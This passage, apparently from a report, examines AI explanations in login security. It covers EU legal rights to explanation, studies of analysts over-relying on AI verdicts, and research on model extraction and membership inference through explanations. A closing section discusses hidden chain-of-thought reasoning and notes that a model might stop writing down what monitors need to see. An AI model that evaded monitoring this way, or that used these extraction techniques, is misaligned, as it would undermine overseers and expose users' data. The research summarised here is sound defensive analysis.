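An audit requirement does not automatically include explanations. Casper and colleagues cite New York City's required bias audits of automated hiring tools as an example of evaluations already mandated by law. An auditor can compare how often such a tool selects people from different groups using only its inputs and outputs. If the tool favours one group, she can report the bias without knowing its cause, though she would need more than this comparison to find the cause.

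European law is less clear. A draft of the EU's AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues read this as requiring documentation, logs and a general account of how the system works, but probably not explanations of individual decisions. They warned that a stricter reading would exclude black boxes from high-risk uses, because nobody can explain them directly and the indirect explanations are unsuitable.

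Article 86 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. They usually cannot test the answer, and the article does not itself require anyone else to test it.

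## What are users and security analysts told, and does it help them?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. This right, in Article 15(1)(h), covers at least decisions made entirely by machine that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. For years it was unclear how much an organisation had to disclose. The main ruling on this is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

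### The customer who could not get a €10 phone contract

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). D&B told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information did not enable her to understand the score. D&B sent her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, so CK went to court again.

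The information D&B had given her showed that she had very good credit. This also seemed to contradict the refusal, which was based on a profile that apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Austrian court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value D&B had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

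The Court of Justice held that CK can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, and D&B cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse. The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

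That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the login that scored 0.80, the company could write: "We used your device, your country and the hour. We would have accepted this login from a device you have used before, or from your usual country. The hour made no difference." The company can check each claim by running the model once.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be true, which most of the standards bodies' definitions do not. If D&B reached one result by equal weighting and the operator acted on another, D&B has to explain how it arrived at the second. The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must allow CK to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice replied that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct, but she cannot learn from that check what D&B did with them.

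D&B had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would compromise such a secret, but the Court found that EU law does not allow a general rule of this kind. A company that claims a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which can demand the evidence behind the company's explanation. The authority or court weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see. It may allow only partial disclosure, but it should not let the company withhold everything.

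The GDPR right probably does not cover every blocked login. A block that the customer can lift by entering a code is much less serious than a refusal of credit, but losing access to a bank account for a month might be comparable.

### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The EU's AI Act divides the work of explaining between the provider, which develops a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. The provider's instructions must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its technical means of explaining an output. Article 86 requires the deployer to give the person affected an explanation. The right to this explanation also covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR right mainly concerns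 decisions made without human involvement.

A bank that has bought a credit model can explain only what the vendor has enabled it to find out, so the second duty depends on the first. But the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, it is 2 August 2028. Deployers also get a grace period for their duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

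It is less clear whether Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, has been postponed. The postponement appears to concern only the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in the chapter on remedies. Read literally, the right has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, it exists only for high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk seem to be among those postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no such system until December 2027. If the literal reading is right, the bank owes its customers explanations sixteen months before its vendor has to supply the information for them.

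Article 86 would probably not apply to the login model on either reading. Annex III does not list account security, and its entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

### What security analysts want to know

An analyst often reads the model's output before a customer hears anything. Many large organisations employ these analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for attacks and sorts real alerts from false ones. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners, including analysts, managers and developers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, and showed them examples of four kinds of explanation.

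Most participants liked all four kinds of explanation. Fifteen thought it would help to see the features that mattered most to the AI's decision, 14 a confidence figure, 16 similar past cases, and 16 the relevant history of the file or address involved. Fewer had seen such explanations in practice. Seven had seen confidence figures in a security tool, and three had seen the most important features highlighted. Most of these opinions are about tools the participants imagined using, and nobody measured whether the explanations improved their work.

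Ten participants wanted to check whether the model was correct, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Highlighted features could serve both purposes. A confidence figure such as "90% malicious" does not show what the attacker did, and no participant mentioned such figures as a way to understand an event. Managers might still find them useful. One participant said they are easy to communicate to business people, and imagined a policy under which staff investigate anything below 70%.

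When the interviewers asked what would be better, participants often wanted information beyond the model, such as who was attacking them and why, which addresses to block, how colleagues had handled similar alerts, and how events fitted together on a timeline. One wanted similar cases only from the last 90 to 120 days, because attackers change their campaigns. Analysts mostly need to know what happened on the network, and a feature attribution, however faithful, can only explain why the model raised the alert.

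However, an incorrect explanation might persuade an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. Several participants feared that explanations would only add work, since analysts already investigate before they act. Even in rule-based tools, a complicated rule can be hard to follow for anyone who did not write it. For most participants, the main obstacle to using machine learning was its false alarms, which an explanation does not reduce by itself.

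*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier deployment in which analysts made little use of an explainable-AI tool and became no more accurate with it.

Language models have given analysts something closer to what Mink and colleagues' participants asked for. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that led the study, reports that the analysts preferred evidence and context for their own decisions. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts wanted help with understanding, analysing or writing commands in 31% of the queries, and help with text in 22%. An analyst might paste in an obscure command from an infected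 computer and ask what it does. The model is then explaining the attacker's command rather than its own verdict, and that explanation is often easier to check because the analyst can look the command up.

In the most detailed recent study, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Many wanted a language model to give its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its assessments. Others doubted that this would protect them. One analyst had found that source citations "are not always reliable", and an engineer observed that a language model can give sound reasoning for a wrong answer.

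Participants rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, above invented facts and data leaks. They mostly blamed human factors such as fatigue, time pressure and lack of expertise. A SOC manager said that after a tool has worked well for a while, somebody might skip a review because that is easier, and skipping reviews could then become a habit. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check the output. Several participants thought language models were most useful to junior staff, while others argued that only experts could spot the errors.

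### How often analysts accept a wrong verdict

Researchers can measure *over-reliance*. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the person agrees with. Under-reliance is the reverse error, when the person disagrees with a correct decision.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides unusually good data on this from security work. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. It reads emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening harmful files) and labels each one malicious or not. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, each of which classified 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdict and a written justification. Another received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but did not know about the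 agent. The control group received them in random order.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For a malicious email, Bono reversed the verdict and attached a justification taken from a harmless email, chosen so that it did not obviously conflict with the malicious email's content. Analysts who saw the agent's output also learned that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

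| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | Agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | Agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Made the same mistake | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Made the same mistake | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. When the agent wrongly cleared an email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack almost three times as often as the control group. Subtracting the control group's 17% corrects the usual measure of over-reliance, because some people would have made the same mistake without any AI. The remaining 29 percentage points are due to the agent's influence.

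Yet the agent also made these analysts more accurate overall. If it clears 100 emails, of which 95 are harmless and five are malicious, then at the rates in the table, analysts with the agent correctly clear about 82 of the harmless emails, compared with about 62 for analysts without it. Analysts with the agent also miss more of the malicious emails, 2.3 compared with 0.9. The agent therefore prevents about 20 false alarms but leads to about 1.4 more missed attacks, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less than about fourteen times as much harm as a false alarm. A phishing email that lets an intruder into a company could easily do more harm than that.

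Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent clears, since they tend to agree with it. Skipping the review saves a lot of time, but analysts who saw the agent's false verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared, and without a review nobody would catch any of them.

The trial does not show how much of the effect came from the justification, because no group saw the verdict alone. The justification was also in a separate text file, while the verdict was on the main screen. Bono attributes 13% to 22% of the productivity gain to verdicts and explanations together, and the rest to the agent's sorting of the queue.

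*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation shown | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
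| Counterfactual, sometimes with sliders to try | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence figure, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People read explanations written as sentences fastest, but novices trusted them too readily. Counterfactuals took more effort but led to more correct decisions, perhaps because participants could use them to test the AI's logic. The study is small, with 96 decisions per style, and Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls its design guidelines preliminary. It had no group without explanations, so even the best style might have been no better than showing the verdict alone. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, which cannot show whether people trusted the AI when they should have.

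### Experiments with other kinds of decision

Outside security, researchers have run much larger experiments that include the missing comparison. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others could not. Those who saw a simple model in full were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow it more closely. Seeing the calculation also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

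This complicates the argument that a readable model lets people catch errors. Rudin's examples of caught errors involve experts who studied a model and its data at length. A support agent, or an analyst with 17 seconds per alert, is more like the participants in the apartment experiments.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave participants tasks based on reviews and law school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

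Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. Because the average covers very different tasks, a particular explanation could still help in a particular job.

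Explanations written by language models have not so far been shown to make people's decisions more accurate. In one experiment in *From Text to Trust*, people predicted incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, and analysis written by a language model had no significant effect on accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares a prediction alone with explanations at three levels of persuasiveness, in an experiment that had 320 participants, judging by its statistics. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but it did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). They seemed to follow it more often with a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation than with none, but the most persuasive explanations did not show this increase.

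Even a rise in accuracy would not prove that an explanation had improved anyone's judgement. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no decisions, and an explanation makes people follow it more often by an amount Δ, regardless of whether it is right. They gain *a*Δ correct decisions where it is right and lose (1 − *a*)Δ where it is wrong, so their accuracy changes by

(2*a* − 1)Δ

Suppose an explanation leads people to follow an AI's yes-or-no answers 10 percentage points more often, without helping them tell good answers from bad ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by 6 points. But an attacker can look for cases the model gets wrong. If the model is right about only 20% of the logins the attacker sends, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 6 points. A company that tests explanations only on ordinary traffic would miss this loss.

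### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they suggest that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain. If an explanation is as hard to check as the original problem, people can reasonably ignore it and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes the answer easier to check.

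"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. An explanation saves little work in an easy maze, which anyone can solve. In a difficult maze, following a path the AI has marked is much quicker than searching for one, and people can see that the answer is wrong if the path runs into a wall. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied on the AI. Earlier studies may therefore have found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance because the explanations saved no effort.

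A marked path through a maze both explains the answer and proves it. If the path leads to the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and it hardly matters whether the explanation reflects how the AI found it. Some security alerts have explanations like this. "The link shows microsoft.com but leads to another address" takes a moment to confirm and is strong evidence of phishing. An analyst can also quickly confirm that the blocked login came from a new device, but that doesn't distinguish a thief from an owner with a new phone.

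This may also explain why the analysts in Bono's trial were more easily misled by wrong "not malicious" verdicts than by wrong "malicious" ones. The agent can point to a suspicious link when it calls an email malicious, but otherwise it can only report that it found nothing wrong, and an analyst has to go through the entire email to check that. The trial did not test this explanation.

One way to reduce over-reliance is to show people the case against the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which these counter-explanations reduced it more than the usual explanations supporting the answer, and proposes showing them only when a user's trust is high. If the model has accepted a login, for example, the analyst might see, "Nobody has used this device on the account before, and the customer's last login was from another country an hour earlier."

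### From the model to the customer

Most of these experiments follow an explanation only as far as the person who sees the AI's output. In the login case, that person is an analyst, and support staff still have to pass the explanation on to the customer. The table below shows one plausible way the explanation of the 0.80 login, with its new device and unusual country, could be passed along.

| Who passes it on | What they pass on | What is lost |
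|---|---|---|
| The explanation program | "Device 0.45, country 0.25, hour 0" | The two facts raise the score more together than separately, and changing either would lift the block |
| The analyst | "New device, foreign country, high risk. Block justified." | The numbers, what the program compared the login with, and any doubt the analyst had |
| The support system, which has room for one reason | "Foreign sign-in" | The device |
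| The support agent | "We blocked a sign-in from abroad to protect you." | Any sign that there was more to the decision |

Everyone in this chain has told the truth, and each has shortened the message for a sensible reason. Suppose the customer is travelling with a new phone and has her old one in her suitcase. She hears that the problem is being abroad, so she waits until she gets home to log in. She could have logged in with the old phone that evening if anyone had mentioned the new one.

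Leaving out the new phone is more serious if the login came from a thief who had rented a connection in the country she is visiting. A message about a blocked sign-in from abroad will not worry her, because she is abroad and may have tried to log in herself. She is the only person in the chain who knows whether she has bought a new phone, and if she has not, a mention of one would have made her speak up.

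Information from the user can also fail to reach the analyst and the developers. She might tell the support agent that she has just bought a phone, which would help the analyst judge the case and help the developers find out how often the model blocks new phones. But the agent may have nowhere to record it except in a note that nobody reads.

There is little evidence about how well such a chain preserves explanations. None of the studies described here follows an explanation from an analyst to a customer and then tests what the customer understood. CK's case, however, is a documented failure. The credit agency, the phone operator and the customer were separate parties, and the explanation she received suggested the opposite of the assessment behind the refusal.

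Language models already write some security reports. One SOC engineer told Thurner and colleagues that the centre was testing them for this purpose but was unsure whether the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later reported that the system was in regular use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. When analysts and the model wrote them together, the summaries could be clearer and take less effort. A well-written summary with a missing detail is particularly hard for the support agent who reads it next to question, because the agent has no other account to compare it with.

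One participant in Mink and colleagues' interview study wanted to be able to remove confidential details before showing an explanation to a customer. A security chief in the later interview study expected that if an AI's mistake let criminals encrypt customers' files, the customers would not care about the technology and would want to know who was accountable. The ICO treats responsibility as a separate type of explanation, which requires no access to the model.

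The company could shorten the chain by having a program write the customer's message directly from the counterfactuals, and giving the support agent the same message along with the scores behind it. To test this, it could show the message to a few hundred customers and ask each of them, "Would we have accepted this login from your old phone?" and "Would we have accepted it from home?" Checking their answers against the model's scores would measure what customers understood instead of how satisfied they felt. The company would still have to decide how much of this to tell a caller who might be the thief.

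## What do explanations reveal to an attacker?

If a company tells a customer "We blocked this login because the device is new," she can fetch her old phone and try again. But a thief can learn from the same message that he has to make his device look familiar. The company often can't tell which of them is asking, so thieves get the same explanations as customers.

How much the reason helps a thief depends on what it mentions. Knowing that the device matters doesn't help him, because he doesn't have the secret code the service uses to recognise a device. But if the message adds that the login would also have been accepted from the owner's usual country, he can rent a connection there, which lowers his score to 0.40 and lets him in. Both details would be useful to the owner, but only the one about the device is safe to give her.

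Explanations can also reveal more than how to get past one block. An attacker who collects enough of them may be able to build a copy of the model (model extraction) or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference).

### Learning what to change

In their review of 57 studies, *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) note that counterfactuals are easy for people to understand but can help an adversary find the change that alters a decision. A counterfactual is meant to communicate that change, so this is hardly a leak in the usual sense.

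An explanation saves the thief time. Suppose he can change twenty facts about his login, exactly one of which would lift the block, and the service locks the account after five more attempts. If he tries the facts one by one, he has a 25% chance of getting in. If a counterfactual explanation names the right fact, he needs only one attempt.

The counterfactual would be worthless to the attacker if none of the twenty facts could lift the block. That condition is the claim in the assurance case that the score does not depend on anything an attacker can set freely. A company that is afraid to publish its reasons should probably ask whether it still believes that claim. But many systems cannot meet it. A malicious-PDF detector, for example, has to judge a file that the attacker wrote, and he can change nearly everything in it.

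### Copying the model

When an attacker copies a model, the company loses whatever its competitors would have paid for it. The attacker can also practise on the copy, trying thousands of login variations without sending any to the real service.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measures how much faster someone can copy an image classifier if each answer comes with its gradient. The copies were trained on the answers and tested on new images.

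| Model copied | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries without |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Small convolutional network, to 95% accuracy | Handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same kind of network | Colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, to 75% accuracy | Colour photographs | About a tenth as many | – |

The one-layer image model in the first row has 784 weights, one for each pixel, and its gradient is those weights times a known factor. One explanation therefore contains the entire model, while an ordinary answer contains a single number. For two-layer networks, Milli and colleagues proved that the number of gradient queries needed to recover the model grows only slightly faster than the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs.

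Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the image, as some explanation methods do, gave practically no protection. The attacker did not need realistic images either. With random noise as input, ten gradient queries produced a copy of the small digit network that was 84% accurate, whereas 10,000 queries without gradients reached only 71%. The advantage of using gradients shrank for larger networks and nearly disappeared when the researchers tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet-18.

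Few companies would send customers raw gradients, but they might well send counterfactuals. These save an auditor many queries, and they work just as well for someone stealing the model. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) compares 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, an attack used 1,000 queries with counterfactuals to copy a model that predicted incomes from census data, and the copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Another attack recovered whole decision trees exactly.

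Results for bigger models are more reassuring. One attack in the review used gradients to copy a photograph classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. Even 2.5 million queries are hard to hide. LIME and SHAP explanations that scored single pixels were too uninformative to help an attacker with images.

Oksuz and colleagues also warn against crediting explanations with all of a new attack's success, since researchers often improve other parts of the attack at the same time. In a study that compared the same design with and without explanations, explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 1.25 to 9.25 percentage points across four image datasets. I trust such matched comparisons more than the very large ratios.

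Switching explanations off does not fully remove the risk, because LIME needs only the model's answers. An attacker who can send enough queries can compute their own explanations, and some of the attacks in the review work this way.

### Recognising people in the training data

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was used also learns the diagnosis. For the login model, membership might reveal who was a customer. If the company trained a model only on accounts that had been broken into, membership might also reveal whose accounts those were.

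*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether an attacker could use a model's gradients to tell if a record was in its training data. Training tends to make a model confident about the records it has seen, so small changes to those records barely affect its output and the gradients are small. Large gradients suggest that the record was not in the training data. The test used equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so random guessing would be right half the time.

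| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Did gradients reveal membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' purchases | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Hospital stays in Texas | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 97% | 29% | No |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 93% | 53% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Census incomes | 85% | 85% | No |

The last two models had hardly memorised their training data, which left little to detect. The photograph models did memorise theirs, and performed far better on those images than on new ones, but gradients vary so much from one photograph to the next that the signal was lost. Shokri and colleagues found that an attacker who could already measure the model's error on a record gained nothing more from an explanation, so explanations reveal most when a service discloses little else.

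They found a much worse leak in explanations that justify a decision by showing the most influential training examples, since these reveal training records directly. For data with many features, an attacker could recover almost the whole training set. Records from minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence.

Later attacks also succeeded on photographs. The best measure of these attacks is how many members an attacker identifies while wrongly flagging very few outsiders. In one experiment on credit data in the review, an attacker using the distance to the counterfactual identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of outsiders. With 10,000 of each, the attacker would flag 513 members and 100 outsiders, so about 84% of the flags would be correct. If the 10,000 members were among a million people, the attacker would also flag nearly 10,000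 outsiders, and only about one flag in twenty would be correct. Several other configurations in the same study did little better than guessing.

Two studies found stronger leaks. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) attacked a model that predicts from brain signals whether a person's eyes are open. According to Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen explanation methods on image classifiers and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had found, although its attacker saw only the explanations, not the model's answers.

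The second result is close to a worst case, because in the main experiments the attacker practised on a model trained with part of the target's own training data, and the researchers kept the best of twenty runs. A more conventional version of the attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of members at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. For several methods, that is little or no better than chance. A company that audits itself may reasonably want the worst-case figure, but it is not an estimate of what a typical outsider could do.

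### Explanations that reveal the person they are about

Someone who was never in the training data can also lose privacy, because an explanation reveals information about the input it explains. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Anyone who knows the weights and averages can therefore calculate the person's exact data from the explanation.

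For other models the result is approximate. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study that reconstructed customers' private data from Shapley reports produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The reconstruction was most accurate for the features that mattered most to the model. Another study inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it.

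These attacks start when someone obtains another person's report, perhaps from a shared mailbox or a stolen database. A support agent who forwards "device 0.45, country 0.25" to a colleague may think the numbers are harmless because they do not include the customer's data. The company should store and delete such reports under the same rules as the data used to produce them.

### ETSI's answer and the limits of the comparison with ciphers

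ETSI's 2023 report includes an annex on threats from openness, which ETSI kept when the report became a technical specification in 2025. The annex applies Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. For AI, ETSI takes this to mean that making a system's algorithms, data and model public should not harm its security. How open a system has to be depends on the context. For a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, ETSI thinks it reasonable to expect full openness at least towards the assessors.

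The principle is good advice about what security should rely on. It does not require a company to publish its threshold, but the assurance case should still hold if a former employee publishes it. Secrecy is also a weak defence for a model that anyone can query, as the copying experiments show.

The comparison with ciphers is less convincing once an attacker learns the secret. A cipher's secret is a short, random key that people can replace in moments, and the old key reveals nothing about the new one. A neural network has no separate key, because its weights are both the mechanism and the secret, and its weaknesses come from the training data. If the company retrained the network that accepted the monitoring program's browser name on the same logins, it would learn the same weakness again, so an attacker who knew the old model's flaw would know a lot about the new one.

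Kerckhoffs' principle works best when part of a system behaves like a key. The login service has such a part, since the code on each customer's device is secret, random and replaceable. The company could test this by giving its testers the whole model and every explanation they ask for, then seeing whether they can get in without a code. A malware detector has nothing equivalent, so its makers can only try to base it on features that attackers cannot change without breaking their programs.

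The principle fits privacy even less well. ETSI includes data among the things that could become public without affecting security, but publishing patients' records itself harms the patients.

ETSI wants transparency to come with an assurance that nobody can steal the model, but says methods to achieve this are "still under study and development".

### What the remedies protect and what they cost

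No single remedy prevents all of these disclosures.

| Remedy | Finding out what to change | Copying the model | Membership inference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail only for developers and auditors | Helps | Helps | Helps | Customers can check less for themselves |
| A short list of coarse reasons | Helps only if the list omits what attackers can set | Should help a lot | Should help | Vague or misleading messages |
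| Query limits | Helps | Helps if the attack needs many queries | Helps little | Honest heavy users run into them |
| Noise during training | No | No | Helps, with a guarantee | Less accurate models and worse explanations |

A company can give **different detail to different people**, depending on what they need. Developers need gradients, auditors need whatever lets them test the company's claims, and customers need a reason they can act on. The company can also vary the detail by time and channel. For example, the login screen could display only "We could not accept this login", while the full reason goes to a device the owner has already confirmed. This would hide the reason from a thief, but also from a customer who has lost her only phone and may need the explanation most. A company that withholds detail as a trade secret may still have to show it to a court or regulator.

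Coarse reasons protect the model because they contain little information. A choice among eight standard reasons conveys at most three bits, while the gradient of a small image contains 784 numbers. But even a coarse reason such as "unusual country" gives a thief enough information to evade the check. The experiments described here measured only numerical explanations and counterfactuals, so the protection from coarse reasons is an inference.

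Query limits would hinder an attack that needs millions of queries, but not one that needs ten. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can also spread queries over many identities. Someone with 100,000 stolen passwords could collect 100,000 explanations without trying any account twice. Counting requests also understates how much the company reveals, since a single LIME explanation may summarise thousands of queries to the model.

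Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record affects the model much. Including a person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. The guarantee also covers explanations computed from the trained model alone. Ezzeddine and colleagues tested values of ε from 1 to 10. At 1, the factor is about 2.7, which is a meaningful limit, but at 10 it is about 22,000. Smaller values of ε require more noise, and Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments in which settings that reduced membership inference also substantially damaged both the classifier and its explanations.

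A company can instead add noise to the explanation and leave the model alone. Ben Hmida and colleagues either combined noise with capping extreme values and deleting small ones, or adjusted the explanation method's settings. This cut leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of usefulness of no more than 3.3%, but it offers no formal guarantee. They measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so the 3.3% figure doesn't show whether the explanations stayed faithful to the model.

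Noise that works against one attack may fail against another. In one copying experiment, altering the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Adding noise only to the model's confidence scores did little to stop membership attacks that used the explanations. An attacker may also be able to request the same explanation repeatedly and average the answers. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 100 answers reduces it to a tenth, while an honest customer who asks once gets the full amount.

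### Why language-model providers hide the raw reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is an explanation that the provider can withhold. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw text. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Anthropic let users read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but switched to summaries with Claude 4 in 2025, which it described as a way to prevent misuse.

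The competitive reason resembles the worry about gradients, because a rival can train a model on another model's reasoning as well as its answers. The reasoning plausibly helps a great deal, but Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on attacks through language models' explanations, so the figures for image classifiers are a poor guide to how much it helps.

If customers can read a model's raw reasoning, the provider has a motive to train the model to make it polite and presentable. A model trained that way might stop writing down things that a monitor needs to see. Hiding the reasoning from customers removes some of that pressure, but it helps monitoring only if somebody else reads the reasoning.

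When a summary replaces a model's reasoning, the company renting the model can't check that reasoning against the decision. For example, a model that reviews borderline logins might write, "Valued customer since 2009, so probably fine", while the summary reads, "Reviewed the account history and found no strong signs of fraud." The summary is partly accurate, but it omits how long the person has been a customer, so the company would have no reason to ask whether a thief could exploit the model's trust in long-standing customers.

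Summaries also make it harder for an auditor to detect omissions by reading more cases. In the earlier example, the chain of thought mentioned the note in a quarter of the decisions that the note swayed, so there was about a 6% chance of finding no mention in ten such decisions. If the summary keeps only half of those mentions, the chance rises to about 26%. An outside auditor who finds no mention of the note cannot tell whether it was missing from the chain of thought or only from the summary.

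In the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a summary such as "looked for information about the evaluation" would have been true, but it would probably have hidden the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

A provider could let auditors read the raw reasoning on its premises without revealing it to competitors. The auditors could also test the summaries by planting a hint, collecting the cases in which the raw reasoning mentions it, and counting how many of the summaries in those cases mention it too. This test requires access to the raw reasoning.
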